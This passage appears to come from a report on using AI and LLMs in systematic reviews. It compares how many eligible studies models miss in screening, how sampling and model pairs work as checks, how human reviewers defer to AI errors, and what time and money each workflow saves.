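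Cochrane considered otto-SR when it invited proposals for AI tools and received 48. Slides published by the National Academies show that Cochrane scored otto-SR 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, an initiative on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. That score is about responsible use, so it doesn't confirm otto-SR's accuracy. Cochrane's AI methods group ranked two other tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, highest.

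*Improving Evidence Synthesis with Artificial Intelligence* reports that another system screened about as well as Otto-SR, with a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 96.8%. But results from other reviews show that it would be risky to expect the same everywhere.

### Triage results vary between reviews

The most encouraging triage result comes from the anhedonia review in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, where GPT-4o kept every study on the final list. The team estimated that triage would have reduced the screening workload by 65% to 86%, depending on the batch. The list had 60 studies in the main review, one in the first update and two in the second, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 94%.

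Conditions were also unusually favourable. The team spent three months adjusting its prompts, aiming to find every relevant record. It turned the criteria into separate true-or-false questions and added the names of drugs that the model might not recognize as relevant. The search also returned 1,151 records without an abstract, which people would still have had to screen. The anhedonia review is a living review, which the team keeps updating, so the team could test its prompts against the human decisions from the first round. A team doing a one-off review would have to create that test first.

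Two other studies show how much the same models' results can vary between reviews. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on five reviews from a department in Bangkok. At the abstract stage, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, and Qwen 2.5 found 77% to 89%. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) tested up to eight models on two psychiatric reviews, one on digital phenotyping (tracking mental health through data from phones and similar devices) and one on how many patients have early symptoms before a first psychosis.

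| Review | Model | Eligible studies lost | Records left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anhedonia | GPT-4o | 0 of 60 | 25% |
| Antivirals after kidney transplant | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 of 21 | 10% |
| Statins | Llama 3.1 | 3 of 30 | 9% |
| Statins | Qwen 2.5 | 7 of 30 | 3% |
| Digital phenotyping | GPT-5 mini | 0 of 63 | 27% |
| Digital phenotyping | GPT-5 | 6 of 63 | 17% |
| Early symptoms of psychosis | GPT-5 mini | 14 of 71 | 9% |
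| Early symptoms of psychosis | GPT-5 | 34 of 71 | 3% |
| Early symptoms of psychosis | Grok 4 Fast, reworded criteria | 11 of 71 | 25% |

GPT-5 mini missed no eligible studies in one review and a fifth of them in the other. The larger GPT-5 missed more in both because it rejected more records. In the psychosis review, it missed nearly half the eligible studies even though it classified 97% of all records correctly.

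The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Looareesuwan and colleagues told their models to reject a record only if the abstract clearly contradicted a criterion, and to assume that missing information might be in the full text. Godhwani and Benrimoh, in their standard prompt, told the models to include an abstract only if it met every criterion. The psychosis review required studies to report explicitly how many patients had early symptoms, and an abstract can easily leave that out. When Godhwani and Benrimoh reworded the criteria to favour inclusion, Grok 4 Fast found 60 of the 71 eligible studies instead of 31, but it also passed 1,896 ineligible records instead of 159.

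The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, but newer models still have this problem. Huotala and colleagues tested newer models in software engineering and found that losses reached 85% in one review. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Llama model matched the 86% sensitivity of a single human reviewer on average across six reviews, but its results varied greatly between reviews, which the average does not show.

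High sensitivity is also of little use if the model rejects almost nothing. Before Yamoah and colleagues trained their small model, it kept every eligible record but also 94% of the ineligible ones. Training made it useful for triage, but it then rejected three of the 34 eligible studies.

When AI is the sole reviewer, it can miss eligible studies at the full-text stage in addition to those it missed at the abstract stage. Looareesuwan and colleagues tested the two stages separately, returning the studies missed at the first stage before testing the second. In one review, Gemini 2.0 Flash found as few as 83% of the eligible studies from their full texts. A model that keeps 90% of eligible studies at the abstract stage and 83% of the remainder at the full-text stage keeps about 75% overall.

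The lost studies may also differ from the ones that remain. Abstracts are more likely to mention an outcome if the treatment affected it. If a model rejects abstracts that don't mention the outcome, it will tend to lose trials that found no effect, and the treatment will look better than it is. A tired human who skips records more or less at random introduces less of this bias.

### Reading a sample of the rejected records

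When eligible studies are rare, a person who checks the AI by reading a small random sample of the records it rejected will learn very little about how many it missed.

GPT-5's results in the psychosis review show why. It rejected 7,516 records, of which 34 were eligible, or about one in 220. If M eligible studies are hidden among N rejected records and someone reads n of them at random, the chance of finding none is approximately

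(1 − n/N)ᴹ

A random sample of 100 of the 7,516 rejected records has a 63% chance, (1 − 100/7,516)³⁴, of containing none of the 34 eligible studies the AI wrongly rejected. The team would probably find nothing wrong, although the AI had rejected nearly half the eligible studies.

In practice, the team wouldn't know that there were 34. If it found no eligible studies in its sample, some could still be among the other rejected records. The last two columns of the table show how many there could be, with 95% confidence, given that GPT-5 had found 37 eligible studies.

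| Rejected records read | Chance of finding none of the 34 | Most that could remain if none are found | Lowest sensitivity still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 220 | 14% |
| 500 | 10% | 43 | 46% |
| 1,000 | under 1% | 20 | 65% |
| 3,000 | almost 0 | 5 | 88% |

To show that GPT-5 had found at least 95% of the eligible studies, someone would have to read about 5,800 of the 7,516 rejected records without finding an eligible study. Triage would then have saved little work. Even that check assumes that the reader recognizes every eligible study.

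Small samples are more useful for detecting large failures. If one record in a sample of 100 rejected records is eligible, the best estimate is that the AI has wrongly rejected about 75, twice as many as it found. The estimate is very uncertain, but a single eligible study is reason enough to stop, find out why the AI rejected it and revise the prompt.

Sampling also works better when eligible studies are common. In the gaze review, GPT-5.4 rejected about 630 records, of which 55 were eligible. A random sample of 50 would have had about a 99% chance of containing at least one of those 55.

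A team can also check whether the AI keeps studies the team already knows are eligible. This takes much less reading, because every record in the test is eligible and any exclusion is an error. But the studies a team already knows are often prominent ones with clear abstracts, so the AI may do better on them than on the rest.

### Sending uncertain records to people

A team can have people read the records the AI is least sure about instead of a random sample. Trevino's *Harnessing AI to accelerate screening in systematic reviews* describes how the HEDCO Institute at the University of Oregon did this for three living reviews in education. The institute used DistillerSR's classifier, an older type of program that learns from past human decisions and scores each new record from 0 (almost certainly ineligible) to 1 (almost certainly eligible).

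The program dropped records that scored below 0.1 and kept those above 0.9. One human and the AI screened records scoring between 0.1 and 0.3, and two humans screened the rest. The program handled 37% of records by itself, and manual screening fell by about half.

The team chose a cut-off of 0.1 because every study it had previously found eligible had scored above 0.3, which left a wide safety margin. At a cut-off of 0.15, the program would have wrongly dropped seven records in the review on preventing depression, while correctly dropping more than 5,000. The margin may be narrower than it looks if the classifier was trained on the same decisions the team used to test it. The team also can't tell whether later updates are missing eligible studies unless someone reads some of the records that score below 0.1.

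An LLM's stated confidence may be a poor guide to its mistakes. Godhwani and Benrimoh asked each model for a confidence score and compared it with the model's performance. In the psychosis review, the average gap ranged from 43 to 79 percentage points across models. Gaps that large are hard to reconcile with the models' making the right decision on 75% to 99% of records, so they may partly reflect how the researchers scored confident exclusions. A team would still need to test the scores on its own review before relying on them.

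Confidence scores are also unlikely to reveal that a model has misread a criterion, because the model can misapply it with complete confidence, and then no person would see the affected records.

### Requiring two models to reject a record

Disagreement between two models is another sign of uncertainty. Under the safest version of this rule, the AI can discard a record only if both models reject it, and a person reads the records the models disagree on.

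The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* used this arrangement with two locally run Llama models. A human settled conflicts between them, and people also checked any decision with a stated confidence below 80%. The team scored the models separately on a test sample, so their sensitivities (67.5% for Llama 3.3 and 80% for Llama 4 Scout) don't show how many eligible records both missed. Both would miss 6.5% of eligible records if their errors were independent, and about 13% if their errors were as correlated as those of the models Sanghera and colleagues tested (φ of about 0.35). The confidence check might recover some of these records.

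The test sample reportedly consisted of 150 randomly chosen records, 80 of them relevant. At that rate, about 1,000 of the review's 1,888 records would have been relevant, but only 390 went on to full-text review. Either the screening lost hundreds of relevant records or, more likely, the sample was not representative, in which case the two sensitivity figures may not apply to the full set.

Godhwani and Benrimoh tested a different kind of pair, in which GPT-5 nano reviewed each of Grok 4 Fast's decisions. In the psychosis review, keeping every record that either model marked for inclusion recovered 31 of the 71 eligible studies, the same number Grok 4 Fast found alone. GPT-5 nano was given Grok 4 Fast's decision and confidence, which may have biased its decisions towards Grok 4 Fast's. It also screened poorly on this review. Keeping only the records that both models marked for inclusion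 recovered just 22 studies.

Models that screen separately may still make the same mistakes. Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, used two models at each stage of a scoping review on the analysis of students' comments about teaching. Qwen3.7-max and DeepSeek-v4-pro screened the full texts, and one of the researchers also judged a sample that included 38 eligible studies. Qwen wrongly excluded four of the 38, and DeepSeek wrongly excluded the same four and one more. If their errors had been independent, they would usually have shared one miss or none. The correlation between their misses (φ) was about 0.88, far higher than for the pairs of models in the earlier screening comparisons.

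In the sample that a human checked, DeepSeek also rejected all four eligible studies that the other model had missed, so adding it recovered none of them. The human recovered all four, but only because they happened to be in the sample. Across all 957 full texts, the two models agreed on including 424 studies. If they wrongly rejected eligible studies at the same rate in the full set, they missed about 50, and the human check recovered only a few.

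That estimate is rough, because four misses out of 38 are compatible with a loss rate from 4% to 24%, and the sample was not random. The reference standard also came from a single person, whose decisions may sometimes have been debatable. When the two researchers judged the same 51 abstracts at an earlier stage, they agreed on only 36.

Eicher and da Silva calculate that leaving out the five studies the human recovered would change the review's main percentages by at most 0.8 points. That loss matters little in a survey of 421 studies, but in a meta-analysis of five trials, one missing trial could change the conclusion.

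## Do human reviewers notice when the AI is wrong?

A person who checks the records an AI has rejected may still miss its mistakes. In experiments, people who saw a machine's answer before giving their own missed between about a fifth and four fifths of its errors, depending on the kind of error and on their experience. Nobody yet knows how often this happens in real systematic reviews. In a commentary on data extraction, Macnamara (2026) lists AI-induced bias among the questions that still need research.

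### How deference undoes a second reviewer

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. It takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer might rely on an AI checker to flag wrong exclusions and hardly glance at the other records. In an error of commission, a person accepts a machine's mistake, for instance by keeping a six-month result that an AI entered in the twelve-month field.

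In the 10,000-record example, a human who judges independently recovers all but 0.65 of the five eligible studies that the AI rejects. Suppose instead that the human accepts a share *a* of the AI's rejections without really reading the abstracts. The number of studies lost is then

5 × (a + 0.13 × (1 − a))

If *a* is one half, the pair loses 2.8 studies, compared with 1.7 for two independent humans. If *a* is 1, the pair loses all five, and the AI is in effect the only reviewer.

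That reviewer may still do better than the human working alone, who would have missed 13 studies. Deferring to an accurate AI can therefore improve a review even though it loses most of the benefit of a second reader. A study that compares people using AI with people working alone will show the improvement but not the loss.

When a human reviewer defers to a wrong answer from the AI, both reviewers get the same item wrong, as happens with correlated errors. But with deference, the AI's answer causes the human's mistake, so hiding the answer from the human prevents it.

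### Experiments on screening and extraction

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making*, a January 2026 preprint, reports the experiments closest to abstract screening. The researchers recruited 977 people: Western graduate students, Western professionals, and Asian participants with bachelor's degrees. They randomly assigned each participant to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. They also varied whether an abstract carried the name of a prestigious journal, a less prestigious one or none.

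The AI's opinion strongly swayed decisions in all three groups of participants. Journal names mattered much less, although they led participants to include more irrelevant abstracts when the journal seemed prestigious.

The researchers assigned the advice at random and gave one group none, so the AI's opinion must have caused the shift. Whether such a shift harms a review depends on how often the AI is wrong, since advice can also move people towards the right decision. Each participant seems to have received only approvals or only disapprovals, whereas a reviewer using a real tool sees both and may learn which to doubt. Wrong disapprovals are more worrying than wrong approvals, because a study that the human then rejects is usually not considered again.

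Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a larger experiment on a task much like data extraction. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value, supposedly extracted by an AI, for a particular year and category of emissions, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on such tables.

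Only the last seven tables were scored, four of which came with a wrong value. Participants judged about two thirds of the seven correctly, not much better than the 57% they would have scored by calling every value wrong. They caught some types of error more often than others.

| Error in the AI's value | Share caught | A similar error in a systematic review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82% | 1.1 instead of 11.1 |
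| Real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% | Participants at the start instead of at follow-up |
| Number that breaks the written definitions | 31% | Standard error instead of standard deviation |

People were worst at catching errors they could spot only by understanding the rules. Trained extractors should catch more of these errors than online workers, but misread definitions are among the errors that matter most in a meta-analysis.

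Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged one as wrong. This group accepted more of the AI's errors, presumably because agreeing was less work. They also rejected fewer correct values, perhaps because searching for a replacement showed them that the AI had been right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. A real review resembles the condition in which people accepted more errors, because an extractor always has to supply the right value.

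Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. Scepticism was not randomly assigned, so something else about these participants may explain the difference. The result is still concerning because people who volunteer to try an AI tool in a review are probably less sceptical of AI.

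Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and unlikely for any one participant, so this result is weak evidence about reviewers whose names will be on the published article.

The experiment can compare ways of checking an AI's answers, but it can't show how many mistakes the AI's suggestions caused, because no group worked without them. Some participants who accepted a wrong value might have chosen it on their own.

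### Why accepting most suggestions does not show bias

*Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019) seems at first to show experienced reviewers relying heavily on a machine. Two thirds of its 41 volunteers had completed at least five systematic reviews. Each volunteer assessed the risk of bias in four trial reports, two unaided and two with suggestions from RobotReviewer, a machine-learning program that predates LLMs. The program rated four features of each trial, such as how the researchers had randomized patients, as "low" or "high/unclear" risk, and highlighted the text supporting each rating.

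The volunteers kept 301 of the program's 328 ratings, or about 92%. A perfect reviewer would also keep 92% if the program were right 92% of the time. If the program were right only 75% of the time and the volunteers kept every correct rating, they would also have kept 17 of every 25 wrong ones to reach 92%. Soboczenski and colleagues compared the program's ratings only with the volunteers' final decisions, so their figures fit either case.

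They argue that the volunteers engaged with the task. People changed the highlighted text in more than a third of the assessments and spent over 12 minutes on each article, about a quarter less than without help. This makes blind acceptance unlikely. However, someone can tidy up a highlight without questioning the rating it supports, and time is weak evidence of care because people in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent as long on the values they judged wrongly as on those they judged correctly.

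One volunteer liked the suggested text "so long as it doesn't make people lazy", and another feared that reviewers would read only the highlighted passages.

A better measure counts only cases in which the AI is known to be wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, counts an answer as automation bias only when it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. But the trainee might have made the same mistake alone, so researchers also need to know how often people make it without seeing the suggestion.

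The researchers could have tested whether RobotReviewer's suggestions swayed reviewers by running the program on the articles that volunteers assessed unaided and keeping its ratings hidden. If unaided reviewers disagreed with the hidden ratings 25% of the time, and reviewers who saw the ratings changed only 8% of them, the suggestions must have swayed the second group. A review team could run the same test on a small batch of its own records before choosing a workflow.

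### What mammography shows

Radiologists' work is somewhat like screening abstracts, because they look through many normal images for a few abnormal ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

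| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That group had only five people, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

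The drop from 80% to 20% may overstate the harm done by wrong AI suggestions, because it compares readers' scores with right and wrong suggestions, and the right ones may have raised scores. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated and made far more errors than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

A smaller experiment did have people read the same images without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans unaided. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, but the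 comparison with unaided reading makes this better evidence that the AI caused the errors.

Those were errors of commission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. If the share of AI-missed eligible studies that a human screener catches fell in the same proportion, it would go from 87% to about 48%, and the human–AI pair in the 10,000-record example would lose 2.6 eligible studies instead of 0.65. This is only an illustration, because the eye-tracking study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

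*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result from a trial of 105,934 Swedish women. The trial randomly allocated their mammograms to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76).

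Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI in the trial gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and also marked suspicious areas. The trial tested these two functions together, so the gain could have come from the marks, from sending the riskiest images to two readers, or from both. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI had not marked them, but if so, the additional cancers found outnumbered these misses.

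The two results are compatible. Suppose an inexperienced reader in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly without help. If that reader scored 79.7% after right suggestions and 19.8% after wrong ones, the AI would improve their average as long as fewer than about one suggestion in six was wrong. In the experiment, nearly one in three was wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes a similar pattern in pathology, where an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to make errors on hard cases.

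The Swedish trial's implications for systematic reviews are less clear. The AI in the trial had one fixed task, whereas each review sets new criteria, and a model that does well on one review may miss most of the eligible studies in the next. Mammography programmes also learn about many missed cancers when women later develop symptoms, but review teams seldom find out that they rejected an eligible study.

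Errors were much more common in the experiments than they would be in screening. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main set in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and 57% of the scored values in Beck and colleagues'. In the 10,000-record example, only about one in 1,800 of the AI's rejections is wrong, so the experiments may understate how many wrong exclusions a verifier would miss. Errors are less rare in AI-drafted extraction, so a checker comes across them often enough to keep expecting them.

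### When people overrule a correct AI

People can also trust an AI too little. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested the mammography equivalent of an independent second reviewer. They used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two British centres. They kept the first radiologist's original decision and replaced the second radiologist's decision with one from a Google AI system. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration.

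After arbitration, the human–AI arrangement was about as accurate as two humans. It found 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for two humans, and its specificity was 96.8%, compared with 96.5%. The detection rates look low because the researchers also counted cancers found up to 39 months later, many of which no reader would have been expected to see.

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, and the other 80 appeared later. Before arbitration, the human, the AI or both had recalled about a third of the women whose cancers appeared later. After arbitration, only 8% to 9% of these women were still recalled.

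The arbitrators sometimes had a good reason for their decisions. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 women. The AI had marked only the wrong place in 36 of them, but in another 24 it had marked only the cancer.

Adjudicators in a systematic review could dismiss eligible studies in the same way, since most of the AI's extra inclusions are wrong. Adjudication therefore matters more when AI replaces a reviewer than when both reviewers are human.

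### Making people check properly

The surest way to keep reviewers from deferring to the AI is to lock in their decisions before they see its answers. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, recommends that humans screen first when a team has little reason to trust its tool.

In screening, deciding before seeing the AI's answer adds little work compared with checking an AI draft, because the reviewer has to read every abstract in both cases and only resolving disagreements takes extra time. In extraction, working separately from the AI loses most of the time it would save, because the reviewer has to find all the numbers. This is another reason to reserve separate extraction for the data that go into a meta-analysis.

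Human-first screening is not fully blind if the AI has sorted the records. Under *ARISMA*'s most cautious option, the AI may still rank them, and *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (2026) reports concern that the ranking could influence inclusion decisions. A reviewer who reaches record 6,000 knows that the AI rated it unlikely to be relevant. Shuffling the records removes this clue, but it also stops the team from seeing the most promising studies early.

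Adjudicators see both decisions, so they need a different safeguard. The team could hide which decision came from the AI. This might stop adjudicators from overruling the AI out of habit, but it may do less to stop them from deferring to it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. This suggests that people checking a colleague's extraction are also at risk, so AI drafts should be judged against that practice rather than against an ideal checker.

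Showing the source passage beside each value makes checking faster and should expose invented values, which have no source passage. But Beck and colleagues' participants could see the whole source table and still missed about 23% of the numbers taken from the wrong place and 69% of those that violated the definitions. In screening, a quote from the abstract can justify excluding a study for a stated reason, such as participants being aged 6 to 12, but not for something the abstract doesn't mention.

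Written reasons are a riskier aid than quotations. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) reports that in a field experiment on screening innovations, people who engaged more with the AI's recommendations to reject overruled them more often, especially when the AI gave its reasons in prose. That shows closer scrutiny, but overruling a recommendation only helps when it is wrong.

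The effort each answer takes may matter more than the explanations on the screen. If reviewers have to give a reason only when they disagree with the AI, they will probably disagree less, as participants did when Beck and colleagues made them type corrections. A team could require a short reason for either answer, but this would use up some of the time the AI saves. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge the AI's values and another correct those flagged as wrong. This removes the incentive to agree, but the second person has to reopen the article for each flagged value.

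A team can measure how well a checker catches the AI's errors by planting some. Before the checker starts, a colleague changes some of the AI's correct values, or labels some known eligible studies "exclude", and keeps a list so the team can reverse the changes afterwards. Suppose the checker catches 15 of 20 planted errors and also corrects 45 real ones. If real errors are equally hard to spot, the AI made about 60, and about 15 remain. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough, and the number remaining could be anywhere from about 4 to 43.

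The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. A checker who catches 82% of mistyped numbers may catch only 31% of misapplied definitions, so planting typing mistakes would make the checking look much better than it is. Beck and colleagues propose spreading such tests throughout a task, but they have not tested whether this makes people more careful. Errors at the start do not seem to, since participants who saw three wrong values first did no better afterwards than those who saw three right ones. Checking twenty extra items takes little time, and the team loses the saving only if the result is so bad that it has to check everything again.

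There is little evidence that warnings or training help people notice AI errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect. Dratsch suggests displaying the system's confidence, but LLMs' stated confidence has been a poor guide to their screening errors, so a high score could make a wrong answer more convincing.

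Rotating checkers might help if people become careless after hundreds of correct suggestions, but none of these experiments tested rotation. Beck and colleagues' participants checked only ten tables, too few to show the effects of a long task. Rotation would at least prevent one person who trusts the AI too readily from checking the whole review. But each new checker needs time to learn the criteria and may apply them differently, which can introduce errors. Choosing the checker well may matter more. The results of the aneurysm study and of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment both favour experienced people, whose time is also the most expensive.

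## How much time and money does replacing a reviewer save?

In a review of 10,000 records, replacing one of two reviewers with AI might save about 140 hours of staff time, roughly an eighth of the work on the whole review. Triage might save about 310 hours. These figures come from the budget below, because most comparisons have timed single steps rather than whole reviews.

### How long a review takes

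Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, found that Cochrane reviews were published a median of 25.7 months after their protocols (the plans for the reviews). *Assessment of publication time in Campbell Systematic Reviews* gives a median of 21 months for systematic reviews of social policy. According to *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, reviews of animal studies took a median of 11.5 months to complete, though their authors had expected them to take 6.8.

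Much of that time is spent waiting. The best recent figures for actual work come from *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency* (Rose, Meneses-Echavez and colleagues, 2025), which used hours recorded by staff at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. The 36 completed reviews it covered, commissioned between 2020 and 2023, took about 610 person-hours and 29 weeks on average. At $80 an hour, 610 hours would cost about $49,000.

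Older estimates are higher. In *Resource use during systematic review production varies widely*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Ellen and colleagues (2021) found two simulations of the total work in a review, which averaged 881 and 1,312 person-hours. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* cites estimates from the 2010s that a review takes over 67 weeks and costs up to $141,194.80.

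Selecting studies and extracting data together took about half the time in the 881-hour simulation, while administration and planning took the largest share in the other. Reviews also vary widely in size. One team that tracked its hours screened 1,694 abstracts, included eight publications and finished in 61 person-hours using older automation tools.

### Why the saving is less than half

If two people read every record and AI replaces one of them, the team saves half the reading time in that step. It must spend some of that time settling disagreements, writing and testing instructions for the model, and checking the model's output. If screening and extraction make up half of a review's hours, even halving the time they take would save only a quarter of the total.

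Triage can save much more because neither human reads the records the AI rejects. In the earlier 10,000-record example, the AI sends the humans 1,085 records, which cuts their initial reading by 89%.

Older tools show the same difference. *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?* (Abogunrin, Muir and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 studies published before late 2023. In one of them, DistillerAI saved about 40% of abstract screening time as a second reviewer and about 80% when it replaced the human reviewers. Three other studies reported savings of 50% to 70% with AI as second reviewer, which is more than removing one of two readers should save. These studies may have measured the saving against one person's time instead of two people's, or the program may also have reduced the first reviewer's reading.

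### Measured time and simulated workload

Many studies report a "workload reduction", usually the share of records that people would not have had to read. Researchers can calculate this from a finished review without timing anyone. *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?*, by Bobrowska, Murton and colleagues, covers 56 studies from a search up to June 2025. The median workload reduction was 65%, based on 25 results, and the median time saving was 60%, based on only eight. A workload reduction probably overstates the time saved, because the records left for people tend to be harder and take longer to judge.

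The best measurement for data extraction comes from Gartlehner and colleagues, who found a median saving of 41 minutes per study after accounting for the human check. That would be about 27 hours for 40 studies.

*Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports a much larger saving. Extraction took about 240 minutes per article for humans, 64.5 minutes for the model with human verification, and 4.5 minutes for the model alone. The form had 106 variables, which may explain why humans took so long. Checking accounted for about 60 of the 64.5 minutes, so a faster model would save little time. A more accurate model might save more if people spent less time correcting it.

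*Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* compared how quickly human reviewers and ISLaR, a platform that uses GPT-4 Turbo, screened articles. ISLaR took 3 seconds per abstract and 7.5 seconds per full text, while the humans took 66 and 81 seconds. The researchers, who worked for Merck and the platform's developer, say this reduces time by over 90%. But if ISLaR replaced one of two reviewers, the other would still need 66 seconds per abstract, so the team would save at most half of the reviewers' combined screening time. The researchers did not measure how long people would need to correct ISLaR's mistakes.

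*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* similarly compares about 10 hours for AI to screen, assess and extract data from the articles with about 116 hours for humans to do the same work in duplicate. It recommends that a person verify the AI's work, which would add to the 10 hours.

Two small experiments timed people working with AI. In one, reported in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two participants picked the ten most relevant records from sets of 100. They took 44.2% less time when a tool called TrialMind had ranked the records first. This shows that ranking helps people find promising studies quickly, but a systematic reviewer also has to judge the other 90 records.

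The other experiment covered a whole rapid review. In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), two junior researchers separately reviewed how new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI and took 117.75 hours. The other used tools including GPT-4 and Claude 2 and took 90.5 hours, 23% less. Most of the saving came from analysing and summarizing the papers, while selecting studies took longer with AI (14 hours against 10). With one person in each arm, the difference could reflect how fast each of them works. The two reviews also had only four studies in common, out of about 20 each.

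Savings in one step may not carry over to the whole review. In the Norwegian data, reviews that used AI in the way the institute's support team recommended took an average of 667 person-hours, compared with 291 for reviews without AI. The AI tools predated LLMs and mainly ranked or classified records. Rose and colleagues suspect that the reviews without AI were simpler or more urgent. Their adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from AI cutting the hours by nearly two thirds to multiplying them by 38. When they counted every review that used AI, recommended or not, the adjusted estimate changed from an increase to a 35% saving, but neither estimate was close to statistically significant.

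The Norwegian team noticed that some reviewers lost the saving by screening thousands of remaining records by hand after a ranking tool indicated that they had found all the relevant studies. Distrust of such tools may be common. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool and most reported saving time, yet people often abandoned the tools. The main barrier was not knowing how well the tools performed.

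### A budget for 10,000 records

The budget uses the same 10,000-record example, with the 100 eligible records now being articles about 40 studies. In the human–AI arrangement, AI replaces one person in abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. In triage, AI only makes the first pass through titles and abstracts, and two humans do everything after that. The other assumptions are:

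- Reading a title and abstract takes one minute, reading a full text takes five, and settling a disagreement takes five minutes of staff time.
- Every arrangement sends 300 records to full text, and the two reviewers disagree about 60 of them.
- When one human extracts the data and another checks them, each study takes 107 minutes. With AI as the extractor, it takes 41 minutes less.
- Writing and testing the instructions takes 40 hours. In triage, one person also reads 1,000 of the records the AI rejected.
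- Staff cost $80 an hour. The model costs 2 cents per abstract and 45 cents for each full text it screens or extracts data from.

The times for full texts, disagreements and human data extraction come from studies that Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues collected. The 45 cents per article is what the metabolic phenotyping team paid for o3-mini. The reading time for abstracts is close to the 66 seconds in the ISLaR study. The remaining figures are guesses.

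| | Two humans | Human plus AI | AI triage, then two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts | 414 hours | 284 hours | 46 hours |
| Full texts | 55 hours | 30 hours | 55 hours |
| Data extraction | 71 hours | 44 hours | 71 hours |
| Instructions and sample checks | 0 hours | 40 hours | 57 hours |
| Total staff time | 540 hours | 398 hours | 229 hours |
| Staff cost | $43,200 | $31,840 | $18,320 |
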